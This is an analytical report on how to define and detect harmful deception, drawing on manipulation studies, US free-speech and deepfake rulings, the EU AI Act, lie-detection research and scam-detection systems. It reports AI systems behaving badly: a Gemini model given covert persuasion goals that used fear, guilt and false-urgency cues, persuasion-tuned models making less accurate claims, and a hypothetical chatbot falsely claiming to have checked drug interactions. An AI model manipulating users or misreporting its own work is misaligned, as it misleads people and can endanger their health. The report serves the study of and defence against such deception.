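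Suppose the health campaign in Case C, which uses frightening but accurate pictures, concerns an epilepsy drug that occasionally causes a dangerous rash. Its posters show photographs of three patients. The captions say that about 1 in 1,000 users develop the rash, and tell anyone who notices the early signs to call a doctor at once and not to stop taking the drug without advice. Doctors agree on these facts, and the captions correct any false impression the pictures might give of how common the rash is. The posters are meant to frighten people, but openly and about a real danger, so the detector should not flag them.

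Now suppose a company selling a herbal alternative puts the same photographs on its website under the accurate heading "These people took this drug", and urges visitors to stop taking the drug today. The page doesn't say how rare the rash is, so many visitors will conclude that it is common. If stopping suddenly gives 1 in 50 users a dangerous seizure, 1,000 visitors who stop will avoid about one rash and suffer about 20 seizures. The website is life-endangering deception, although it contains no false sentence. Tarsney's test gives the same result if most patients who read all the evidence would keep taking the drug.

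A third use of the photographs involves no false belief. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts open health warnings with an attempt to make film audiences quit smoking by flashing pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond. If the epilepsy campaign flashed its photographs this way, it would be trying to influence viewers who could not notice the attempt or think about it.

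| | Posters (Case C) | Seller's website | Hidden frames in a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a claim of fact? | Yes | Yes | None that viewers can notice |
| Is the fact settled? | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Is the selection misleading? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it bypass or impair reasoning? | No | Perhaps, by rushing people | It tries to |
| Is it harmful deception? | No | Yes | No, though it is manipulative |

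An appeal that bypasses reasoning is not harmful deception unless someone also forms or keeps a false belief. Signs of manipulation are still worth recording because a false belief is more dangerous when the message also hurries people into acting on it, leaving them less time to find out the truth.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and is open about its goals. Manipulation gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the manipulator deliberately causes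 a false belief.

That arrangement does not fit a detector that is also meant to detect honest error. The seller in Case B gives buyers what he takes to be good reasons to drink bleach. He causes a false belief without trying to bypass their reasoning, so he deceives in the wide sense without manipulating. The hidden frames manipulate without deceiving, so it is better to treat the two categories as overlapping than to place one inside the other.

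Cohen, a legal scholar, uses Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as *hidden* influence that often exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Open influence can use the same weaknesses. For example, a smartphone app that helps people quit smoking may apply peer pressure, but its users know what it is doing and want the result. By contrast, a tobacco company that pays social media stars to include cigarettes in their posts hides its intention, even though everyone can see the cigarettes.

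Openness is a useful sign of legitimate persuasion, and the epilepsy posters would pass on that basis, but it is not a sufficient test. A salesman who is open about wanting a sale can still wear down an exhausted pensioner's ability to think by keeping her on the phone for three hours.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the method of influence itself, and they hold that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the method succeeds and the change is bad for the person. If the hidden frames led a smoker to quit, they would cause process harm but have a good outcome. Case B is closer to the reverse, since the seller argues sincerely but his customer may die.

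The distinction helps explain why the detector has two separate targets, danger to life and loss of consent. Danger to life is an outcome harm, and a system that looked only for bad methods would miss the bleach seller. Loss of consent can be a process harm alone, as when a surgeon tricks a patient into an operation that goes well, so measuring only damage would not catch it.

### The DeepMind experiments

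To measure both kinds of harm, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two dietary supplements they preferred. About a third then read information cards, while the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

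The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both conditions. In the explicit condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or by giving up part of a cash bonus to support a cause, back an investment or try a supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and explained this at the end.

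They searched the model's replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making the person doubt his or her surroundings
- making the person doubt his or her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the covert goal. A language model counted the cues. The researchers had checked its judgments against human ones only for policy conversations, so they reported no rates for finance or health.

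These percentages do not measure deception, because only false promises and false urgency or scarcity are false by definition. The most common cues included appeals to fear and guilt, which can accompany true statements. A judge that looked for appeals to fear could easily flag the epilepsy posters.

A detector that flagged any conversation containing a cue would also flag many conversations. If cues occurred independently across replies, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one cue about 37% of the time at the lower rate and 84% of the time at the higher. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would reduce both figures, but a detector that flagged a third of the conversations in which the model was told not to deceive would still be a poor way to identify deception.

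Counting cues did not reliably predict who would change their minds either. In public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to commit to a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly, even though one used cues more than three times as often. In finance, both versions again did better than the cards on most measures, and explicit instructions helped only in strengthening opinions that people already held. In health, the model with explicit instructions reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

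Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that tests a chatbot on Americans discussing policy therefore learns little about how it will affect Indians choosing supplements.

### Why success is not evidence of deception

In two of the three subjects, a model instructed not to deceive still changed more minds than the cards did. The instruction does not prove that every reply was honest, and the model did hide its goal, which Cohen would count against it. But there is an innocent explanation for much of its success, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer a person's questions and objections.

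Research on political persuasion is consistent with this. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The amount of information in the models' replies affected persuasiveness most, and much more than tailoring messages to the individual did.

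The information a model gives can be false, however. Hackenburg and co-authors checked more than 460,000 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is a good reason to fact-check the claims of any system tuned to persuade. It does not show that the false claims changed people's minds, or that a particular person who changed her mind had heard one.

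Successful persuasion is weak evidence of deception, even if falsehoods help persuade people. Suppose that 5% of conversations contain a material falsehood, and that those conversations persuade 50% of people while honest ones persuade 40%. About 6% of the conversations that persuade someone then contain a falsehood, only about one percentage point more than among all conversations.

As AI systems improve, people will be more tempted to infer deception from persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI models were already more persuasive than political consultants and than people with an incentive to persuade. People do not usually accuse a champion debater of lying because she wins, but they may suspect a trick when an AI system is this persuasive.

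### False speech under the First Amendment

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to punish falsehoods. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration.

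Six of the nine justices held that the Act violated the First Amendment, but they disagreed on why. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, noted that the law allows governments to restrict speech because of its content only in a few traditional categories, such as defamation, fraud, true threats and speech that forms part of a crime. Falsehood in general has never been one of them. The Act applied to a lie told to anyone, anywhere, whether or not the liar stood to gain, and a government with that power could draw up an endless list of subjects on which lying was a crime. Kennedy also thought the Act was unnecessary, because people had ridiculed Alvarez as soon as his lie came out and an online list of medal winners would expose other impostors.

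Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred to weigh the harm that a law does to speech against the good it achieves. He pointed out that lies can protect privacy, comfort the sick or stop a panic. A ban on lying can also frighten honest people who are unsure of their facts, and officials can use it selectively against their opponents. He thought that a narrower law could protect military honours without these dangers. The three dissenting justices would have upheld the Act because it covered only lies about hard facts that the speaker knew personally.

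Breyer explained that laws against fraud and similar offences survive because they target lies that are especially likely to hurt someone. Fraud laws typically require reliance and injury, and perjury laws cover only statements under oath that matter to the case. Laws against inventing a terrorist attack cover lies that will foreseeably do serious public harm, or are very likely to. Kennedy likewise accepted that governments may restrict false claims made to commit fraud or to obtain money or other valuable things, such as a job offer. Congress followed this reasoning in 2013. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, the new Stolen Valor Act applies only to people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

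The conditions for harmful deception narrow the detector's targets in the same way. The recruiter in Case A has no plausible free-speech defence, because his lies are part of a serious crime.

*Alvarez* also supports treating settled and disputed facts separately, a distinction that five justices drew. Breyer agreed with the dissent that laws against false statements about religion, history or the social sciences also threaten true speech, but he saw less danger in laws about easily verifiable facts.

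Case B is harder. Kennedy wrote that even in some cases of fraud and defamation, a false statement loses protection only if the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The bleach seller meets neither condition, but the FTC can still act against him because he is selling something. If a patient who sincerely believes in bleach recommended it to others without being paid, her posts would be as dangerous as his, but a law that punished her for them would be much harder to defend.

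Kennedy's usual remedy for false speech is true speech, which here means warning the writer's readers. He took the idea from a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, who said it applies only "if there be time" for the true speech to work. A warning may come too late for a reader who is about to drink bleach.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so it does not stop a company from labelling or removing posts on its own service. But if a legislature required companies to run a detector and act on its findings, courts would examine the requirement as a restriction on speech.

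### Election deepfakes

Several American states have tried to restrict deepfakes about elections. Deepfakes are realistic pictures, videos or recordings generated or altered by computer. California's AB 2839 covered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It prohibited showing candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said, if this was likely to damage their reputation or electoral prospects.

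Christopher Kohls was one of the people who challenged it. In July 2024, he had published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page maintained by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California nevertheless argued at one stage that a voter could have believed it.

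In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez struck the law down. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned automated calls that had used a fake voice of President Joe Biden to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the law was far too broad, for several reasons:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one, so it discriminated between viewpoints.
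- It let almost anyone who received a fake sue over it, whether or not the fake had harmed them.
- It did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury, as the law of fraud does.
- It allowed satire only with a disclaimer so large that it could fill the screen, which the judge said "would kill the joke".
- California had not shown that fact-checking, replies and existing laws would fail.

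He overstated the point about fraud. American courts can convict a person of mail or wire fraud even if the scheme deceived nobody. But those offences concern schemes to obtain money or property, and AB 2839 had no comparable limit. His objection to viewpoint discrimination is much stronger, because it would apply no matter how likely the harm was.

Mendez suggested that a narrower law might cover, for example, falsehoods that actually cause voter intimidation, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. The time, place and method of voting are settled facts that people act on directly.

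A related California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled against it earlier the same month. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists briefs from January and March 2026 but no appeals court decision.

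Hawaii's law also failed in court. It prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked it on 30 January 2026. She objected that the law relied on a risk assessment based on officials' "value judgments and biases" instead of requiring actual harm, as quoted in Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win over Hawaii government's 'war against political memes'*. She also rejected its disclaimer rule because a forced label would change the message of a satirical work, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*.

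Park's objection to risk assessment matters here because a detector that acts before anyone is hurt has to assess risk. The objection is weaker when the risk is physical. Chemists and doctors can say what bleach does to a stomach, while whether a video might "change voting behavior" is largely a political judgment. Most election deepfakes also fall outside the detector's task because they neither endanger life nor invalidate a particular agreement. This leaves some serious deception, including the fake Biden calls, for other people to handle, but it keeps the system out of arguments over which jokes about politicians are acceptable.

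The rulings on disclaimers suggest that even mild responses can do harm. A label can spoil satire almost as thoroughly as removal does, so labeling every uncertain case is not a cautious policy.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems, not speech in general. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans a practice if it meets all of these conditions:

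1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
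5. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, all the conditions must be met. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The epilepsy posters would not violate the ban even if an AI system had designed them, because they help people make an informed decision. The herbal company's website is outside the ban if no AI system was involved. If the company's chatbot gave visitors the same misleading picture and persuaded them to stop their medicine, the chatbot would probably meet every condition. Case D, the chatbot that falsely claims to have checked two drugs, is unclear. The user may be seriously harmed, but a false claim that nobody designed may not count as a "purposefully" deceptive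 technique.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, explains the ban. The ban can apply even if the company behind a system does not intend significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it may build up over time. Lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, should not fall under the ban if it follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

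The commercial exception gives a detector little help because it exempts advertising that is already lawful, so someone still has to decide whether the advertisement misleads people. The medical exception is more informative because it rests on consent. A therapist may use techniques that work below a patient's awareness if the patient has agreed to the therapy, much as poker players agree to bluffing.

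European law lets regulators act when harm is merely likely, and the American judges objected most to that feature in the laws they reviewed. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the American laws governed what citizens may say about politicians, while the European ban covers products and applies only where significant harm is likely.

An earlier draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques and systems that exploited a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and only where physical or psychological harm was likely. Cohen argued that this draft concentrated on hidden content, such as pictures that flash by too quickly to see, and that the greater threat came from systems that learn an individual's weaknesses and exploit them with visible content. She also objected that the draft treated some groups as vulnerable and everyone else as not, and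 that neither the draft nor the papers behind it explained what manipulation was.

The final text addresses the first criticism well. It adds manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones, and Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, which goes further than Cohen's own emphasis on hidden influence. The final text also now covers financial harm. The Act still does not define manipulation, although the Commission's guidelines partly make up for this.

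Article 5(1)(b), the companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, only partly addresses her point about individuals. It now mentions individual people as well as groups, but the vulnerability must still come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Suppose the operator of a gambling app learns that one customer bets most recklessly after quarrelling with his wife, and sends him offers on those evenings. His weakness is not on the list, so regulators would have to show under Article 5(1)(a) that the offers were purposefully manipulative and that his losses were significant. If the offers are accurate and he understands them, a deception detector has no grounds to flag them.

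## Detecting deception by people

A detector with a good definition of harmful deception still needs evidence that a particular person is deceiving someone. Some of that evidence comes from the person's wording, voice, face or pulse. The rest comes from public records, earlier messages, and the accounts the person uses to send messages and collect money.

Evidence about the speaker can fail to identify harmful messages. The man in Case B sincerely believes that bleach cures cancer, so he gives no sign of lying. The recruiter in Case A is lying about the office job, but his first message may be word for word what an honest recruiter would write.

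### Wording and demeanour

People in many cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018), but such beliefs do not help them much in detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

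People asked to distinguish truths from lies recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because they tend to believe what they hear. If half the statements are lies, they accept 57% of all statements as true. Someone who accepted 57% of statements at random would recognise 57% of truths and 43% of lies, so listening to the speaker improves each figure by only four percentage points. Police officers, detectives and judges do no better than students.

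People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are hardly any right ones to look for. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. Bella DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review of 158 possible cues favours the second explanation. Most of the cues had no connection with lying, and the rest were generally only weakly related to it. Teaching a person or a machine which signs to watch for cannot help much if the signs are this weak.

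Impressions of honesty also depend on who is speaking. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who seemed less so. Baby-faced people tend to seem honest, while people who look nervous tend not to. A detector trained on human impressions would rate nervous-looking people as less honest.

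### Text classifiers

A program can compare thousands of statements and may find patterns that people miss. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott et al., 2011) introduced a collection of 400 truthful hotel reviews and 400 invented ones. Human judges did little better than chance at telling them apart, but the best classifier was right nearly 90% of the time.

That figure probably overstates how well the program detected lying. The truthful reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and the invented ones came from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. A classifier could therefore score well by telling travellers from paid workers. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and report that about a quarter of the studies they reviewed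 used this collection of reviews or its successor.

A review of 25 years of research covers 289 reports and 6,136 models that classify written or transcribed statements. The pooled results of 3,653 models give an estimated average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. That is much better than unaided people, but only slightly better than trained coders, who reach about 70% when they score statements by hand for features such as the amount of detail.

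Even 74.4% may overstate a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. Models were on average 4.7 percentage points less accurate when tested on a different dataset from the one they learned from, and fewer than a quarter of the models had been tested this way. Loconte and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model that detected lies about opinions failed on lies about intentions. Detectors may also do poorly in Case A, because the recruiter is lying about what will happen to the worker, whereas 42% of the reports used tasks based on fake reviews.

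Researchers also often train and test detectors on doubtful labels of who lied. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In 75 reports, researchers inferred who was lying, for example from the opinions of human raters, who detect lies only slightly better than chance. In the most common design, researchers ask some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, then trust them to comply. But liars may mix in true memories, and truth-tellers may add invented details without noticing.

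More advanced models have helped surprisingly little. Language models that researchers trained specifically for the task were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted to classify the statements, were 1.2 points less accurate than the simple models. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature only up to March 2025, so their results do not cover the most capable models of 2026. A newer model might do better by using broader knowledge of the world to identify implausible claims, but it would then be checking claims against facts rather than detecting signs of lying in the wording.

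The pooled accuracy is also based on an equal number of lies and truths, which is rarely realistic. When 90% of the statements were of one type, the average model was right 83.6% of the time. A program that always guessed the more common type would have been right 90% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues count only deliberate deception, so even a perfect classifier of this type would label the bleach seller's pitch truthful. It might also label the recruiter's message truthful if he had copied it from an honest advertisement or had a chatbot write it, since the wording would then reveal little about him.

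### Voice, face and physiology

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. These are signs of arousal, and an honest person who fears she won't be believed may be as agitated as a liar. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening a whole workforce for a few spies is much harder, because almost everyone tested is innocent.

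Voice-stress programs, which look for signs of strain in recorded speech, have done worse in independent tests. Kelly Damphousse and colleagues tried two of them in an Oklahoma jail in a study for the US Department of Justice. They asked recent arrestees about their drug use and compared the answers with urine tests. The programs flagged 15% of the people who lied and 8.5% of those who told the truth. If half the people had been lying, the programs would have been right about 53% of the time, which is no better than unaided human judges.

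Software that reads faces has had less independent testing. In iBorderCtrl, a project funded by the European Union, an animated border guard questioned travellers while a program analysed their expressions. A reporter for The Intercept answered 16 of its questions honestly in 2019, and the program judged four answers false. One interview is not enough to establish an error rate, but false alarms this frequent would be a serious problem at a busy border.

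Newer AI models can analyse video and sound as well as text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested several on deception datasets, including one of courtroom testimony. Researchers who work with such testimony infer who was lying from the court's decision. If a court convicts an innocent woman, they label her truthful denial a lie, and a model trained on these labels may learn how people look when courts disbelieve them.

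The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if police, border or asylum authorities use them "as polygraphs or similar tools". The Act permits high-risk systems but imposes requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Classing lie detectors as high-risk does not imply that they work. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer who used software to pick out applicants with nervous voices would probably break the law, but analysing only their written answers would not break this rule.

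### Comparing claims with records

As long as the reference basis covers bleach, comparing claims with it can catch Case B, which defeats every method that looks for signs of lying. The comparison takes three steps:

1. Extract a claim that someone could check, such as "this phone number belongs to your bank".
2. Retrieve evidence about it from a register, a reference work or the web.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

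*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a scam detector that checks a sender's identity. It extracts any web addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from a message, along with the name of the company the sender claims to represent. It then looks up the company's official details and compares them with those in the message.

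Each step can fail. A program may extract a number that belongs to the recipient, so Adnan and colleagues told theirs to ignore such numbers. They report that an earlier program, SmishX, failed at the retrieval step because it took the top search result for a company's name to be its official website, when a Wikipedia page, an app store or a directory sometimes ranks higher. At the last step, SmishX missed fraudulent texts that gave a false phone number but looked mostly right, with professional wording and a real link to a company's website.

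Errors accumulate across the three steps. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Checking general claims is harder than checking phone numbers. AVeriTeC, a 2024 competition, tested systems on claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. A verdict counted only if the system also found adequate evidence for it, and the best of 21 entries scored 63%. AI models have improved greatly since then, so current systems probably make fewer errors, but they still can't check a claim if the record they need doesn't exist.

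The main difficulty with Case A is that a search could confirm the recruiter's details even if he had borrowed a real company's name. It might show that the employer exists and has an office in the city he named, and that the salary is normal for such work. The claim that needs checking is that he acts for the company, and the best way to check it is usually to contact the company using details that did not come from him. If the search finds nothing about an employer, the system should leave the question open, because many small, honest businesses leave few traces online.

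### The course of a conversation

The largest losses often come from frauds that develop over many messages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025. Reported losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. In the table below, the average loss is the total loss divided by the number of complaints, including some that involved no loss.

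| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing (messages from someone posing as a trusted sender) | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | $363 million | $14,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| False technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
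| Business email compromise (redirecting a company's payments) | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |

Phishing is the most common complaint in the table and costs victims the least. A single well-timed email can redirect a company's payment, but investment and romance frauds usually take weeks or months. A detector that read each message separately would be best at catching the frauds that cost victims least.

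These figures count complaints, not proven crimes, and they leave out victims who are too ashamed to report a fraud or don't know it happened. They also understate some harms. Losses from employment fraud have grown fivefold since 2023, but financial losses don't reflect the full harm to a worker held captive abroad, as in Case A.

In many frauds, a request is suspicious because of when it comes. Asking to move to another messaging service is ordinary between friends, but less so from a stranger who has just mentioned an investment. Adnan and colleagues' system therefore keeps a running summary of the conversation, including who the other person claims to be and appears to be. It writes the first summary after three messages, then reviews the conversation every five messages if it detects no threat and every two if the threat is high. The summary saves the system from rereading a long conversation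 each time, but it may leave out a detail that matters weeks later.

The system flagged all 83 conversations in a public collection of romance frauds, but a program that flagged everything would have had the same score because every conversation was a fraud. On another 278 conversations, covering eight types of scam, the system was right 97.8% of the time, with about six errors. This is a good result, but the system's developers, Adnan and colleagues, assembled these conversations themselves, and some of the scams were simulations written with the help of a language model.

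In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of four specialised language models missed 4.5% of the scams in one dataset. Its F1 score, which combines the share of scams it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.90. If F1 was calculated in the usual way, about 15% of the conversations it flagged were innocent. The models classified whole conversations, but a real victim may have paid before the conversation ends.

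Judging a conversation is harder while it is still going on. *PreScam* (2026) found that general-purpose language models were worse than smaller, specially trained ones at estimating how close a scam was to its end. They could write a plausible next message for the scammer but often failed to predict what he would do next. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) lists further problems from research on phone calls, including missed scams, biased training data, and a trade-off between waiting for more evidence and warning the user in time.

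Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested five language models on this kind of live judgment. They built 300 conversations between a person looking for a home and someone offering one. In 60 of them nothing was wrong, and in each of the others one link in the chain of trust was broken:

- The contact was not who he claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the organisation he named.
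- The contact was real but had no control over the property.
- There was not enough independent evidence to tell whether the offer was genuine.
- The offer was genuine, but the contact directed the payment or documents to an unauthorised place.

They wrote each conversation in three styles, including one that sounded like a typical scam and one that sounded especially legitimate. At up to five points, the model had to choose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and identify which link, if any, was broken.

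Individual models intervened in 0% to 96.3% of the scams. None explicitly endorsed an unsafe request, so a model that never warned anyone would have received a perfect score on a test that checked only for bad advice. Models also sometimes warned for the wrong reason or identified the broken link without giving a warning. The strongest models had the most trouble when a real person offered a property he did not control. Advice to "verify" counted as an intervention, which makes the top score easier to reach. The scammer's messages were fixed in advance, so he could not argue against a warning as a real scammer might.

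The four links suit Case A well, and Xu and colleagues tried a similar list on job offers. An evaluator would ask whether the recruiter acts for the employer he names, whether the employer has this job to fill, whether anyone else has confirmed the offer, and whether the worker's passport and any payment are going through the employer's normal channels. The evaluator can rarely answer any of these questions from the recruiter's first message. If the recruiter refuses ten days later to let the worker telephone the employer, that is strong evidence on the third question.

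A warning's timing also affects how people judge the evidence for themselves. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people listening to simulated scam calls became more suspicious when they saw, at each stage, what the caller would probably say next. Those who received a single alert, when the caller asked for financial information, did not differ significantly from those who received none. The researchers had told everyone to expect possible scams, so the effect on unsuspecting people could be larger or smaller.

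Google and other companies already offer scam warnings on phones, but few independent tests have measured how often those warnings are right. Such tests are difficult because they require access to private conversations. The detector raises the same privacy problem, since it may read about a user's health, debts and love affairs to find one fraud. Adnan and colleagues chose models that can run on the operator's own computers partly for this reason. They also avoid opening suspicious links through outside services, because a link may contain a code that identifies its recipient.

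### Accounts, identities and payments

Fraudsters can rewrite a message in seconds, but they need an account to receive the money. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that appeared to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a bank account. The FBI learned of the fraud and had the account frozen. A month later, someone tricked a city government in Oregon into sending over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it, without anyone having to analyse the wording of the second email.

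But the owner of that account was also a victim. Someone had deceived the owner in a separate scam and told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Payment records can therefore show that money is going to the wrong place without showing who is dishonest. A system should require less evidence to hold a payment than to accuse the recipient.

Speed also matters. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That success rate is high, but the amount saved equals only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

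Waiting for victims to complain is often too slow. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people it believes are victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of the 3,780 people it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded. Asking a user whether she trusts the other person is therefore a poor way to detect this fraud, which depends on her trust. The fraud can also endanger victims' lives, and the FBI referred 38 of these victims for help to prevent suicide.

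Account information can also connect conversations that look unrelated. One user may see a single job offer, while the messaging service can see that the same account has sent it to 400 people, or that it shares a device with accounts that other users have reported. In Case A, this may be the strongest evidence available before the worker travels. It helps little in Case B, because a sincere seller may use his own name and an ordinary bank account.

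Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency frauds and, according to the FBI, use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. The worker in Case A might end up in one of their compounds, writing to investors under threat. A cluster of fraudulent accounts may therefore be evidence that both investors and workers were deceived, and the person typing the messages may need rescuing.

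No single company sees the whole of a deepfake financial fraud. In an interview for *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud* (Hendrix, 2026), Anya Schiffrin, who has studied how governments respond to these scams, describes a chain that runs through social media platforms, telephone companies, banks and whatever the criminals use to launder the money. A platform may see the advertisement but not the payment, while the bank sees a payment that the customer insists is voluntary.

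Acting against one part of a scam operation may not be enough. Hendrix mentions that Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam networks in an operation with police, but he finds it hard to tell whether this will have much effect. The number of closed accounts is a weak measure of success because criminals can open new ones.

These signals also produce false alarms. A new account, a foreign phone number and a device with several users are common among fraudsters, but also among recent immigrants and families who share a phone. They are better used as reasons to check a claim than as proof that it is false.

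### Synthetic media

Detecting synthetic media means finding out whether a computer generated a picture, recording or text. This is a different task from detecting deception, because deception depends on what the material leads people to believe.

| | Honest use | Deceptive use |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | A video of a flood, with the correct place and date | The same video, presented as a flood in another town today |
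| Synthetic recording | A doctor's safety advice in a copy of her own voice, made with her permission and labelled | A copy of a daughter's voice, asking her parents for bail money |

A perfect detector of synthetic media would miss the old flood video and flag the doctor's advice. It would probably also miss most reported fraud. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses in 2025, about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, according to the FBI. But many successful frauds do not need AI. Marwick describes a popular advertisement that offered a full rack of a well-known company's spices for $20. So many people lost money that the company put a warning on its website.

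Detectors of synthetic text also have trouble with unfamiliar material. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained programs to recognise answers written by ChatGPT, then tested them on text from five other language models. Each score is the probability that a program ranks a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One program scored at least 0.976 on every new model when the texts came from the same collection as its training data. On a different collection of questions, another fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, although a third stayed above 0.9. Testing a detector only on the kind of text it was trained on would miss this weakness.

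Asking a language model whether a text is machine-written is unreliable. *C-ReD* (2026) tested this on Chinese text and found that language models generally failed even on text they had written themselves. They did much better when researchers told them about the subject area or described the style to look for.

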